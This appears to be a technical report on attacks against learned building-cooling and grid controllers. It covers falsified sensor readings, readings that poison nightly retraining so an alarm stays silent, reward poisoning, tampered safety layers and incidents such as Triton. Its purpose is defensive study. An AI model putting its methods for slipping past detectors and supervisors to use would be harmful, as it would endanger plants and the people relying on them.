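The same study supports the earlier warning about random tests. Random noise of up to 20% of each reading's range had no significant effect on consumption. But an attacker could cancel the saving from the policy that could choose any charging rate by changing readings by about 6% of their range. The attacker needed only a record of the policy's readings and commands, not a copy of the policy. The policy limited to 20 fixed levels withstood changes of up to about 13%.

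### The same false readings and a conventional controller

Testing whether learning makes a controller more vulnerable requires giving the same false readings to a conventional controller. Chen and colleagues did this on two simulated grids, one with 6 connection points and one with 39. The controllers set the output of generators and batteries, and lost reward for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. Two were learned policies, called PPO and A2C after their training algorithms. The third was a predictive controller that planned its commands with a simplified model of the grid. The attacker could query each controller but could not see its internal workings, and could change the readings by up to 5%.

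The table gives the average rewards. Values closer to zero are better.

| Grid | Controller | Correct readings | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Predictive controller | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 points | PPO policy | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 points | A2C policy | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 points | Predictive controller | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 points | PPO policy | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
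| 39 points | A2C policy | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the small grid, both learned policies performed better than the predictive controller with accurate readings but far worse with false ones. In a separate test where the attacker targeted one power line, the PPO policy overloaded that line for more than eight hours out of 24. Overloading can damage a line or cause it to disconnect, so it is a hazard in the sense used here.

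Two details weaken the comparison. The search for harmful readings treated each controller as a smooth function. This suits neural networks, but the search may have missed the worst readings for the predictive controller. The PPO policy on the larger grid also did better with random errors than with correct readings, which suggests that it had not learned the task well. The gap is still wide on both grids and for both policies.

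Conventional controllers can also do badly, and in different ways. Ge, Norouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks*, simulated five rooms heated by a heat pump in winter, using one controller with simple feedback rules and one predictive controller. An attacker who knew the building's equations falsified one room's temperature by up to 5°C to make the heat pump work harder.

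The heat pump's energy use barely changed under the feedback rules, but one room's valve operated 980 times instead of 33. The predictive controller could change a valve only once every five minutes, which limited valve wear, but the heat pump used about 23% more energy. The predictive controller still kept the rooms closer to their setpoints than the feedback rules did.

Ge and colleagues say that three months of this attack shorten the heat pump's life from 15 years to 13.2, but that doesn't follow from their energy figures. If wear is proportional to energy use, three months at 23% above normal would shorten its life by about three weeks. A loss of nearly two years would require an attack that lasted for much of the machine's life.

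Which controller is safer therefore depends on the harm in question, so the cooling plant's policy and its fallback controller need the same test.

### Cost, discomfort and hazard

None of these four studies describes a separate safety layer between the controller and the equipment. They differ in most other respects:

| Study | What the attacker knew | Size of the change | Conventional comparison | Harm measured |
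|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Nothing; the errors were random | Any value from 10 to 40°C | None | Discomfort |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | The policy's weights, or only its past readings and commands | Mostly 3 to 13% of each reading's range | The home without a learned controller | Electricity use and peaks |
| Chen and colleagues | The controller's answers to queries | 5% | A predictive controller, which lost much less reward | Overloaded lines and bad voltages |
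| Ge and colleagues | The building's equations | Up to 5°C in one room | Two conventional controllers and no learned one | Equipment wear and energy use |

Only the grid experiment measured something close to a hazard. The absence of a safety layer matters most there, since a layer that checked line loads might have stopped the overload, but only with accurate readings or a margin of the kind derived earlier. In the battery experiment, a fixed limit on the command would have had no effect, because the policy was allowed to choose every charging rate that the attacker induced.

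Discomfort figures are of little use for assessing a server room. A violation rate of 1% in August is about seven hours. Those hours would hardly affect the servers if they were spread over the month in five-minute periods, but a single seven-hour stretch could shut them down. An experiment on data-centre cooling would therefore have to report the highest temperature reached and how long it lasted. Experiments that falsify the inputs of a learned data-centre controller are harder to find than those on offices, homes and grids.

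Evidence for chemical plants is also thin. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant in which four reactants give off heat as they form two products. The plant is unstable without feedback. The controller kept learning while it ran, and in one scenario the attack cancelled the effect of its commands.

The experiment measured regret, the extra cost compared with a fixed controller chosen with hindsight. The attack disturbed the plant instead of falsifying a reading. The simulation modeled the plant with linear equations in eight state variables. Such equations are normally accurate only near ordinary operating conditions, so they are a poor guide to a reactor that is starting to overheat.

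### False readings that enter retraining

In all these experiments except the chemical one, training ended before the attack began. A controller that engineers refit every day, as in the Trane trials, can also learn from the false readings, and a slow change is the hardest to notice.

Suppose a program predicts the supply temperature from other, correct measurements and raises an alarm if the thermometer reading differs from the prediction by more than 0.5°F. An attacker lowers the reading by another 0.05°F each day, so after 40 days it is 2°F too low. If engineers refit the program every night on the last ten days of data, the readings in that data are on average 1.7°F too low by day 40, and the program's predictions are too low by about the same amount. The reading is then only 0.3°F below the prediction, so the alarm does not go off.

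A copy of the program last fitted before the attack would raise the alarm on day 11. A program refitted on all past data would also raise it then if it had started with 300 days of correct readings, because 40 bad days would shift its average by only about 0.1°F. The Trane team retrained on all the data collected so far, which gives some such protection. However, a model fitted to a long history also adapts slowly to real changes, such as a new chiller, and adapting to those changes is one reason to refit.

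The reward can reinforce the error. Warmer water often saves energy at the chiller, so the drifting policy earns a good reward even though the electricity meter is accurate. Repairing the thermometer doesn't end the problem immediately. A program that has learned to expect readings 2°F too low will treat the first correct ones as 2°F too high, and may raise its first alarm only after the repair.

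Part of Xu and colleagues' defence learns how the building behaves from readings taken during its first eight days of operation, and they assume that nobody has falsified those readings. If the assumption is wrong, the defence learns the false temperatures as true.

An attacker could also falsify readings from the meter that supplies the reward. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studied false rewards in toy tasks. Its policy adapts to a new task using the rewards in its recent history, without any change to its weights. In one illustrated case, the attacker raised the reward for reaching a goal from 2 to 3. After another round of training against the attacker, the policy ignored the same falsification. To learn to discount false rewards in this way, a cooling plant's policy would first have to be trained against a realistic version of the attack.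 The toy task does not show how many days of biased data would change a chiller setpoint.

### Defences under stronger attacks

Xu and colleagues' defence replaces doubtful readings with estimates. One network predicts the room temperature from the last 20 minutes of readings and commands. A second network compares the prediction with the raw reading and passes on whichever seems more accurate. When four-fifths of the readings were false, the defence cut the violation rate in the one-zone building from 11.2% to 0.2%. In the four-zone building, the average rate across zones fell from 48% to 1.2%, though energy cost was 24% higher than with correct readings.

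The defence was weaker when false readings came in runs. With isolated errors in 40% of readings, the average violation rate in the four-zone building was 0.8%. When errors lasted five minutes each and affected roughly the same share of readings, the rate was 8.8%, and the worst zone was outside the comfort band 18% of the time. An attacker would have no reason to stop after five minutes, and a run longer than 20 minutes would fill the network's entire history with false values. Xu and colleagues did not report runs that long.

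Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks before it is deployed. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested a version in which a second learned program falsifies the policy's readings during training, and the two are trained alternately. The resulting policy was almost immune to that program. Its performance also fell less than an ordinary policy's under every other attack they tried, including ones that used its weights. But it used more electricity when it wasn't under attack, and in some cases this extra consumption outweighed the protection. They don't recommend the method in general for this task, although they think it could suit a large energy store, where an attack would do more damage. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020) applies the same idea to attacks that alter the policy's commands.

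Limiting the controller to fixed charging levels was simpler and worked better. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained two policies with the same algorithm, one with 20 fixed levels and one that could choose any level. An attack that changed each reading by at most 3% of its range, small enough to look plausible, raised the score for electricity use by 0.104 with free choice and by 0.025 with fixed levels. A small error in a reading often leaves the best of 20 levels unchanged, whereas a continuous output can change with every error. The fixed levels did not worsen normal performance, but they hardly reduced the abrupt swings in demand. The policy with free choice also needed 80 times as much training and a different reward, so the fixed levels were not the only difference between the two policies.

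In a cooling plant, the equivalent would be to let the policy choose chiller setpoints only in whole degrees. This would reduce the effect of small, precisely chosen errors, but a thermometer that read 2°F too low could still move the setpoint by two steps.

Smoothing has a similar limit. A smoothed policy adds random noise to many copies of the reading, computes a command for each and uses the average. This removes sharp reactions to tiny changes. But where the policy's response is roughly linear, a reading that is 2°F too low still produces the command for that wrong temperature.

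Conventional controllers can also be designed from the start for the worst plausible error. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) simulated a building that adjusts its power use to help the grid, with false readings that pass the building's fault-detection rules. A controller designed for such errors reduced the deviation from the requested power by more than 60%. Here too, the false readings worsen service to the grid but do not endanger the building.

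Other defences try to return the system to a safe state after an alarm, and *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) cites several such methods. Their effectiveness is limited by the detector that triggers them. The detector in *Defending against cyber attacks in building HVAC systems* (2025) clearly outperformed conventional fault-detection rules, but its true-positive rate was only 48.2% for attacks on sensors, compared with 78.9% for attacks on control signals.

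Broda-Milian and colleagues found a promising signal for detectors. In their least conspicuous attack, a statistical test could not distinguish false readings from genuine ones by their values, but it separated them easily by the changes from one reading to the next, because the attack altered each reading without regard to the one before. The test used a year of data and the true readings for comparison, which an operator would not have. An attacker who knew about the test could also choose readings that change more smoothly, such as the slow thermometer drift in the retraining example.

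### From a simulator to a real site

Simulation is well suited to comparing designs because the experimenter can repeat the same hot afternoon with the same false readings and change only one part of the design. It can also show which commands are most sensitive to false readings. On the larger grid, Chen and colleagues found that the attack hardly changed the power output of two generators but changed other commands a good deal. An engineer with similar results for a cooling plant would know which commands need the tightest limits and which readings need a second sensor.

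The rankings hold only for the harm and the attack that the experimenter chose. The ranking of Ge and colleagues' two controllers reverses when harm is measured by energy use instead of valve wear. A design may also survive every attack in a simulator because the search for attacks was weak. Broda-Milian and colleagues increased peak demand under attack from 11% to 93% above the level without a controller by changing the attack's aim but not its size.

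Simulated attackers are often unusually well informed. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) sorts earlier attacks on learned traffic-signal controllers by what the attacker must know and control. Most require the policy's weights, the reward, the complete traffic state or many coordinated vehicles. The paper regards an attacker who sees one approach to a junction and can send a limited number of false reports as the realistic case. The battery experiments have the same bias, since their attacker could alter most of the 31 inputs at once.

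Results from such attackers help estimate how severe an attack could be, but not how likely it is. In the cooling plant, the likelihood depends partly on facts that a simulator of water and heat doesn't include, such as whether the signals from the supply thermometer, the chiller's status output and the electricity meter pass through the same equipment, and whether a technician walks past the chillers every hour.

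## Incidents and tests in which the safety layer was altered

Most of the simulated attacks falsified a sensor reading, which a second sensor could in principle expose. An attacker who changes the safety layer can leave every reading accurate, so a second sensor would not reveal the change.

In the earlier data-hall example, the rule 13 − 4 × load fraction limits the chilled-water setpoint to 9.4°C at a load of 0.9. If an attacker changes the 4 to 0, the layer permits 13°C, which is 3.6°C too warm. The load reading is still correct and the electricity meter confirms it, so every check on the inputs passes.

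The margin for sensor error doesn't help much either, because if the layer still subtracts 0.4°C, it permits 12.6°C. An engineer who recalculated the margin from the altered rule would conclude that no margin is needed, because the rule no longer depends on the load.

A smaller change is harder to notice. With a coefficient of 3, the water can be 0.9°C too warm at a load of 0.9 but only 0.3°C too warm at a load of 0.3, so an inspector who visited on a mild night, when the load is low, would find little wrong.

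A thermometer in the server room will eventually show the air warming, but by then the hazard exists, and the reading doesn't identify its cause. To find the altered number, an engineer has to read the rule in force or send the layer a test command that it should reject. A test command can miss some alterations. At a load of 0.9, a test setpoint of 11°C exposes a coefficient of 0 but not a coefficient of 3, because with a coefficient of 3 the layer still rejects anything above 10.3°C.

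### Four kinds of alteration

An attacker can change the safety layer's limits, the rule that switches between the policy and the fallback controller, the handling of rejected commands, or the fallback controller. These changes look different to the policy and the operator, and they affect the plant at different times.

| What changes | What reaches the policy | What the operator's screen shows | Effect on the plant |
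|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Warmer setpoints now take effect and may earn more reward | Correct temperatures and no alarm, unless the alarm has its own limit | Water up to 3.6°C too warm at a load of 0.9 |
| Switching | Correct readings of a broken limit, while its commands still take effect | Water over the limit with the policy still in control | The warm spell lasts until someone intervenes |
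| Rejections | A command that the layer should have stopped takes effect | No rejections, or "rejected" beside a setpoint that the chiller is holding | An unsafe setpoint reaches the chiller, or stays there too long |
| Fallback controller | Nothing unusual until the transfer, then readings of a plant it no longer controls | "Conventional control" while the temperature rises | Normal until the transfer, then unsafe |

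The switch has to act before the water reaches its limit, because a second chiller takes time to start. If the chiller takes ten minutes to start and the water warms by 0.1°C a minute, an attacker who raises the switching point to the limit causes the water to exceed it by 1°C. If the attacker removes the switch instead, the water keeps warming, by 6°C in an hour at that rate. If the attacker makes the switch act far too readily, the fallback controller runs most of the time, which wastes energy and might lead the owner to blame the policy.

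If an alteration suppresses rejections, a manager may see the number of rejected commands fall from twenty a week to none and conclude that the policy has improved. An alteration that delays the replacement setpoint is harder to notice, because the log still records each rejection correctly. If the setpoint reaches the chiller twenty minutes late, the water can warm by 2°C before it arrives. Having the chiller report the setpoint it is holding would expose both alterations.

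If the fallback controller has been altered, an operator who responds to a problem by switching off the policy causes harm by handing the plant to rules that now hold 13°C instead of 9°C. The replacement value in the earlier loss scenario creates the same risk on a smaller scale, since the safety layer falls back on it for a single command. The less often the fallback runs, the longer such a change can stay hidden. In the Trane trials, the conventional sequence ran on alternate days, so operators would probably have noticed a badly damaged one within two days. In a plant that leaves its policy in charge for months, the damage could go unnoticed for that long.

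### The Triton case

The best-documented alteration of a safety system took place in 2017 at an industrial plant that US government reports do not name. The plant's safety instrumented system used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the malware used in the attack, also known as Triton. The malware added code to the controller's firmware, its built-in software, while the firmware was running in memory. This code let an attacker read and change the controller's memory and run other programs on it.

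FireEye, the security firm that investigated, reported that some of the safety controllers entered a failed safe state, which automatically shut down the process and led the owner to investigate (quoted in CircleID, 2017). Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), also writing for FireEye, say in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers caused the shutdown inadvertently.

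The attackers' further plans were never publicly established. Security Affairs quotes the investigators as having only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage. CISA thought it very likely that someone had built a companion attack on the process controls, but nobody had revealed one by 2019. The public analyses describe what the added code made possible but do not report that it changed any particular shutdown limit. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an earlier analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, warned that bugs might have kept the malware from making its intended changes. It is therefore unclear whether the plant ever ran without working protection.

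No learned controller was involved. A safety instrumented system also does not choose or pass on setpoints, and ICS-CERT reasoned that degrading one will not make a correctly functioning process misbehave. That reasoning would hold for a cooling plant's safety layer that could only reject commands, but not for one that can also replace them, because an altered layer could then cause harm without a second attack.

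Triton's additions existed only in the controller's working memory. ICS-CERT notes that the permanent copy of the firmware cannot be changed, so an engineer who compared that copy with an approved version would have found a perfect match. Similarly, a limits file that matches its approved copy does not show which coefficient the safety layer is using at that moment.

The fail-safe design is harder to apply to a data hall. Stopping the process was a safe response to a fault in the safety controllers, and it also alerted the owner. A data hall can't safely stop its chillers, so its safety layer needs another response to an internal fault, such as running every chiller at full cooling.

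### Lockouts in buildings

In October 2021, a German engineering firm asked Limes Security, an Austrian company, for help with an office building it had lost control of. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that attackers had erased the programming of three-quarters of the building's control devices, then set a password that stopped the firm from reloading it. The password was a security feature of KNX, a building-automation standard common in Europe, and was meant to prevent unauthorised changes.

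In the talk *House of Br1cks*, Eberstaller, one of the investigators, says that the lights, heating, ventilation and shutters stopped working, as did a dentist's equipment, which had no compressed air. The building had hundreds of devices. The manufacturers considered the locked ones beyond repair and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

For several weeks, people ran the building by hand, switching the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. Limes eventually recovered the password. It worked on every device, and the firm had the system running again within half an hour of entering it. The attackers left no ransom note and the system kept no logs, so their identity and motive are unknown.

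This is the closest of the four alterations to a damaged fallback controller. If a learned policy had been running the building, its commands would have had no effect, and the conventional controls would have been gone too. The hotel described earlier relies on its existing building controls as the fallback, so the same attack there would disable both ways of moving the valves. Restoring control would take both the password and a stored copy of the devices' programs, and the German firm still had its copy.

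The lockouts have continued. Schneider Electric's security notice *Spacelogic KNX* (2022) mentions confirmed reports of attacks on homes and buildings that use KNX. In July 2026, CISA (2026) added the weakness behind the lockouts to its list of weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit.

### Refrigeration attacks in 2026

In October and November 2026, attackers changed temperatures directly. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) says they took over the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets overnight and switched fridges and freezers to heating. The stores had to throw away the spoiled stock. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) says the attackers set temperatures as high as 50°C. About three weeks later, a second wave reached shops in several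 other European countries.

No food freezer needs a setpoint of 50°C, so even a generous fixed cap would have rejected it. The goods warmed up, but it is unclear from the reports whether the controllers had no such cap or the attackers removed or bypassed one.

IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers* reports that attackers tried to manipulate temperature and defrost settings at three sites of the French national blood service, but monitoring alarms alerted staff in time. Help Net Security mentions a temperature spike in the cold rooms. Infosecurity Magazine puts it at 110°C, which is hard to believe as a room temperature and may have been a setpoint. The alarms still worked after the attackers had reached the settings, but they might have failed if they had been stored alongside those settings.

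In August 2026, the US Defense Department was treating freezer malfunctions at military stores as suspected hacking. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* cites a Reuters report that identified at least six affected stores. Reuters could not establish whether investigators had found a cause, so the malfunctions are not yet evidence of an attack.

Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) reports that US agencies also warned in November that staff might lose sight of the current temperatures. IT-Administrator's *Wenn Hacker die Kühlung übernehmen* describes a laboratory test in which researchers from the security company Claroty controlled a refrigeration unit's compressor, fans and defrost cycles while changing the displayed temperature independently of the measured one. An attacker could therefore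 let a cabinet warm up while its display still showed the operator a cold temperature. The test shows that this is possible on such equipment, but it is not evidence that anyone did it in the supermarkets.

None of these reports mentions a learned policy, but they show that changing a few settings is enough to make cooling equipment damage its contents.

### A supervisor on separate hardware

If ordinary software can't be trusted to keep its own rules intact, the supervisor can run on separate hardware. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2013) describes the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which builds on Simplex, a design in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one before the plant leaves its safe region. The complex controller runs on an ordinary computer, while the simple controller and the switch between them run on a separate chip that the designers assume an attacker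 cannot alter.

The chip also monitors how long the complex controller's program takes to run. Control programs do nearly the same work in every cycle, so extra code changes their running time. If a cycle takes too long or finishes too soon, the chip switches control to the simple controller, even if the plant is still behaving normally.

Mohan and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep upright. The program ran 50 times a second, and the chip accepted running times between 4.6 and 5.7 microseconds. The researchers added short loops of arithmetic to imitate malicious code. Even the shortest loop pushed the running time outside the accepted range. The chip could detect a change of 0.6 microseconds, and did so within 5.7 microseconds.

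The researchers also tested an attack without the timing monitor running. The compromised controller applied the maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest. Ordinary Simplex, which monitors only the plant, detected the attack after five control cycles. That is 100 milliseconds at 50 cycles a second, although the paper's results table gives 10. The researchers conclude that the pendulum stays safe even if an attacker defeats the timing check, because the simple controller still takes over.

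This is good evidence that an isolated supervisor can contain a compromised controller, but the experiment assumed the chip was trustworthy, so it provides no evidence about attacks on the supervisor. The timing check would also be of little use against the altered coefficient, because multiplying the load by 0 takes about as long as multiplying it by 4.

Mohan and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have only moved the problem to the chip. They answer that the chip only has to keep the plant safe, so engineers can improve the complex controller without changing the chip. They also assume that updates are rare and never made remotely. Both assumptions suit a pendulum better than a cooling plant, where engineers adjust limits as equipment and seasons change.

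A plant could keep its adjustable limits in software and put one fixed cap on separate hardware. In the data hall, a hardware cap of 13°C would not counter the altered coefficient. A cap of 11°C would reduce the excess at a load of 0.9 from 3.6 to 1.6°C, but on a night with a load of 0.3 it would keep the water 0.8°C colder than necessary. Putting the whole load rule on the separate hardware would remove the excess if the load reading is correct, but someone would then have to go to the hardware for every legitimate change to the rule.

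The supervisor also has to monitor the right quantity. Mohan and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and in one instance drove motors that normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz. They acknowledge that a Simplex switch that did not monitor motor speed would have let those commands through. Stuxnet also hid its changes from the plant's engineers, so a check of the running rules is unreliable if the altered controller supplies the copy for inspection.

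The Triton attack changed safety controllers even though they were specialised machines, separate from the process controls. This is a reason for caution about relying on separate hardware in general.

### Whether the attacker needs the learned policy

An attacker who can rewrite the safety layer may well be able to command the chillers directly. Attackers who want quick damage and don't mind being discovered therefore generally don't need a learned policy. The supermarket attackers did their damage without one.

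An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to choose among methods that differ in how much the attacker must change and where the change can be seen.

| Route | What the attacker has to change | What still looks normal | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | A setpoint or operating mode, within any limit that still applies | Readings and rules | The record of commands, then the temperature |
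| Falsified input | One reading, plus any others that a check compares with it | Rules and equipment | An independent sensor |
| Altered limit only | One number in the layer, and the policy's own copy if it has one | Readings, and commands from the usual source | A check of the running rule, or a warm room at high load |
| Altered limit and direct command | Both | Readings | The record of commands, then the temperature |

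In the third route, the attacker only loosens a limit in the safety layer. The policy then moves to the harmful setpoint without further intervention, because warmer water often earns more reward. A hand-written sequence with a fixed setpoint of 9°C would stay at 9°C even if someone loosened the limit to 13°C. A sequence that resets its setpoint to save energy might drift upward too, so the difference comes from optimisation rather than learning specifically. The policy's commands also look like good optimisation, because they come from the authorised source and reduce the energy bill.

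This concealment makes the attack's outcome less certain. The policy may have its own limit, pumping costs may make warmer water uneconomic, or the weather may stay mild for weeks. Direct commands are more predictable, and combining them with an altered limit is more predictable still. That combination resembles the two-part attack that CISA suspected behind Triton.

Triton also shows that an attacker who has access to the process controls may still target the safety layer. Tripwire reports that the intruder had already reached the system that operators use to run the plant and could have shut the plant down from there, but went on to the safety controllers. FireEye believed the aim was to cause as much damage as possible. Attacking the safety controllers took considerable effort. At a second site, the same group was inside for almost a year before it reached the safety system's workstation,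 according to SC Magazine. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* explains that the malware worked on only one controller model and a small range of firmware versions. The limits in a building management system may take far less effort to change, since staff edit them as part of their work.

On present evidence, an owner should first deal with direct changes to setpoints, because attackers have already made them. The owner should next check for altered limits in the safety layer, because this is easy to do and the other defences don't cover them. No public case shows an attacker using a learned policy in this way.

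### How the known cases came to light

That absence is weak evidence, because the few known cases were all discovered through an obvious disruption. Triton was discovered when a plant shut down, the German lockout when the lights stopped working, and the supermarket attacks when food spoiled. A coefficient of 3 instead of 4 would have caused no such disruption. At worst, the owner would have noticed a few warm afternoons and perhaps called a chiller technician.

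Public accounts of these incidents are incomplete, partly because the people who know most have reasons to withhold details. Limes Security kept its clients' names confidential, and the US reports on Triton omit the plant details that would show how close it came to harm. Investigators of the attack on the German building had a theory of how it happened but no logs to test it against. The refrigeration reports are recent and may change as the investigations continue.

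The cases also can't show how often safety layers are altered. Nobody has published how many plants have a comparable safety layer, how many attackers have tried to change one, or how many unexplained limits engineers have quietly corrected. An engineer who finds a wrong coefficient will usually assume a colleague made a mistake, and can't check this without a record of who changed it.

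## Whether operators can override in time

People limited the harm in some of these incidents. Staff at the French blood service reacted to monitoring alarms in time, and others ran the German office building by hand for weeks. Designers of learned controllers also rely on people being able to intervene. Google's operators can leave AI control at any time, and those at ENEOS Materials can return the column to conventional control. The designers treat a person who can always take over as the last safeguard, whatever happens to the policy and the rules around it.

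The operator needs an accurate view of the plant, enough time, the skill to run it by hand and a working command path. The command path is the easiest to check. An engineer can press the override at a quiet time and check at the chiller whether the setpoint has changed. This would expose the fault in the earlier scenario, where the screen showed "manual" while the policy kept control. The other three depend on how fast the plant heats up, what the operator can see, and how years of supervising automation affect the operator's skill.

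### The time condition

An override prevents the loss only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_recover < t_limit

Timing starts when cooling first falls short of the heat load. Detection ends when the operator realises something is wrong, decision ends when the operator issues the override command, and recovery ends when the temperature stops rising. The limit on the right is the time the plant would take to reach a dangerous temperature if nobody intervened.

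Ordinary control loops can delay detection. As the chilled water warms, the coil valves open further and the fans speed up, so the room stays at its setpoint until the valves and fans reach their maximum. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the failure is beyond control. An operator who watches the valve positions would notice the problem earlier than one who watches the room temperature.

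Recovery can take longer than everything else combined. Dickens (2013), in *The Heat Is On But The CRACs Are Off... Now What?*, modelled a data hall that loses mains power and has no battery backup for its cooling. Air and water flow again after 30 seconds, but properly chilled water doesn't reach the cooling units for eight and a half minutes, because large chillers restart slowly. One example in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, assumes a twelve-minute chiller restart. If an attacker has stopped the chillers, an operator who reacts instantly may still have to wait this long. If the chillers are still running, lowering their setpoint should work sooner.

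### How fast a server room heats up

In Dickens's comparison, the air entering the servers stayed below his limit of 90°F (32°C) with 1.5 kW of heat per rack, but with 4.5 kW it passed 100°F (38°C) within 30 seconds of the airflow stopping. When the fans and pumps restarted, they cooled the air somewhat because the water in the pipes was still cold. At full load, the amount of water he assumed would take about four minutes to warm by the 10°F it normally gains. After that, the room with 4.5 kW racks spent ten minutes or more above the limit.

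Other estimates for air-cooled rooms vary widely. Mission Critical Magazine's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* cites an Opengate Data Systems study that found that a typical data centre with 5 kW per cabinet shuts down from heat within three minutes of a power outage, and one with 10 kW in less than a minute. This appears to be the study that Active Power, a seller of backup equipment, commissioned and that the magazine described in *Study Examines Impact of Power Outages on Data Centers*.

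A university experiment at a similar density gave much longer times. Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues ran 242 servers at full load in 16 cabinets, at about 5.5 kW per cabinet, and stopped the fans of the cooling unit. Air at the inlet of the hottest server of one model took 44 minutes to reach 32°C. For the hottest servers of the other two models, it was still below 32°C when the fans restarted after 46 minutes. The supply air had started at 15°C, and the servers' own fans kept drawing cold air from under the floor. When the researchers opened the doors of the enclosed aisle five minutes into the failure, the first model reached 32°C in 26 minutes instead of 44. The starting temperature, the layout and the part that fails can therefore affect the time available as much as density does.

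Liquid cooling leaves operators less time. In many dense AI servers, coolant flows through a metal plate on each chip, and there is little liquid to absorb heat if the pump stops. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that the servers are affected within seconds if the coolant stays liquid, and after 30 to 60 seconds if it boils at the plate. Servers submerged in a tank of coolant have minutes, often tens of minutes.

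ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals, reports measurements in which liquid-cooled servers at full load ran for about 30 seconds before slowing down to protect themselves. Those servers used at most 160 watts each, much less than today's. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds, "leaving little margin for operator intervention". Schneider Electric sells cooling equipment, but ASHRAE and Davis and Bizo broadly support the claim. Slowing down protects the chips, so the loss may be computing time instead of hardware.

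| Cooling and heat load | What stops | Time until the stated effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, 1.5 kW per rack | All cooling, with flow restored after 30 seconds | Stays below 90°F | Dickens, model |
| Air, 4.5 kW per rack | All cooling, with flow restored after 30 seconds | Over 100°F within 30 seconds | Dickens, model |
| Air, 1 to 6 kW per rack | All cooling, with none restored | Too hot everywhere after about 5 minutes | Lin and colleagues, model |
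| Air, about 5.5 kW per cabinet, enclosed aisle | Fans of the cooling unit | 32°C at the inlets after 44 minutes, or not reached | Tradat and colleagues, experiment |
| Cold plates, coolant stays liquid | Coolant pumps | Servers affected within seconds | Davis and Bizo, estimate |
| Cold plates, coolant boils | Coolant pumps | Servers affected after 30 to 60 seconds | Davis and Bizo, estimate |

Several of these times are shorter than one five-minute control cycle. If the pumps stop just after the policy has taken its readings, the servers may overheat before it issues another command. An operator whose screen updates on the same cycle would see the failure just as late.

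### When the cooling is only reduced

The figures in the table are all for a complete loss of some part of the cooling, but an unsafe setpoint usually only weakens cooling. ASHRAE notes that in earlier studies of liquid-cooled servers, a full pump failure affected the available time much more than a partial one.

One of the air-cooled rooms modelled by Lin and colleagues holds 2,880 cubic metres of air and 100 racks of 545 kg each, which together give off 400 kW. By a rough calculation, the temperature would rise by 6.9°C a minute if all that heat went into the air, which is in line with the 5°C a minute or more that they consider possible. If the racks were solid steel and warmed as fast as the air, the rise would be only 0.8°C a minute. The room would therefore take between one and nine minutes to warm from 25°C to 32°C.

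If the plant still removed nine-tenths of the heat, the same rise would take ten times as long, between ten minutes and an hour and a half. An operator who needs three minutes to notice, five to decide and 8.5 to restore full cooling would take 16.5 minutes in total. That is too slow after a complete loss of cooling in this room, but it could well be fast enough after a bad setpoint.

Keeping a room warmer saves energy, but Lin and colleagues point out that it also leaves staff less time to react. They cite an estimate that each degree Celsius added to the chiller's setpoint saves about 3.5% of its power. If the policy lets this room run at 27°C instead of 25°C, the margin to 32°C shrinks from seven degrees to five, and the time available to react falls by 29%.

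Engineers can recover some of that time. Dickens recommends battery power for the fans and pumps, which removes the first temperature spike after an outage, and a tank of chilled water to provide cooling while the chillers restart. The batteries help only if the power fails, and they will not restart a pump that an attacker has commanded to stop.

### What supervision does to skill

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, and takes away the practice they need to do them. She cited studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has watched an automatic plant for years may now be an inexperienced one.

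Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators would supervise a process they had never run. The ENEOS Materials column could face this problem, although operators who once ran it by hand can still draw on that experience.

She also noted that operators taking over a manually controlled process came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor who has to act in the first five minutes has no time for this. People also can't watch for a rare fault all day, because even motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour when little happens on the display. An alarm therefore has to monitor for such faults, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

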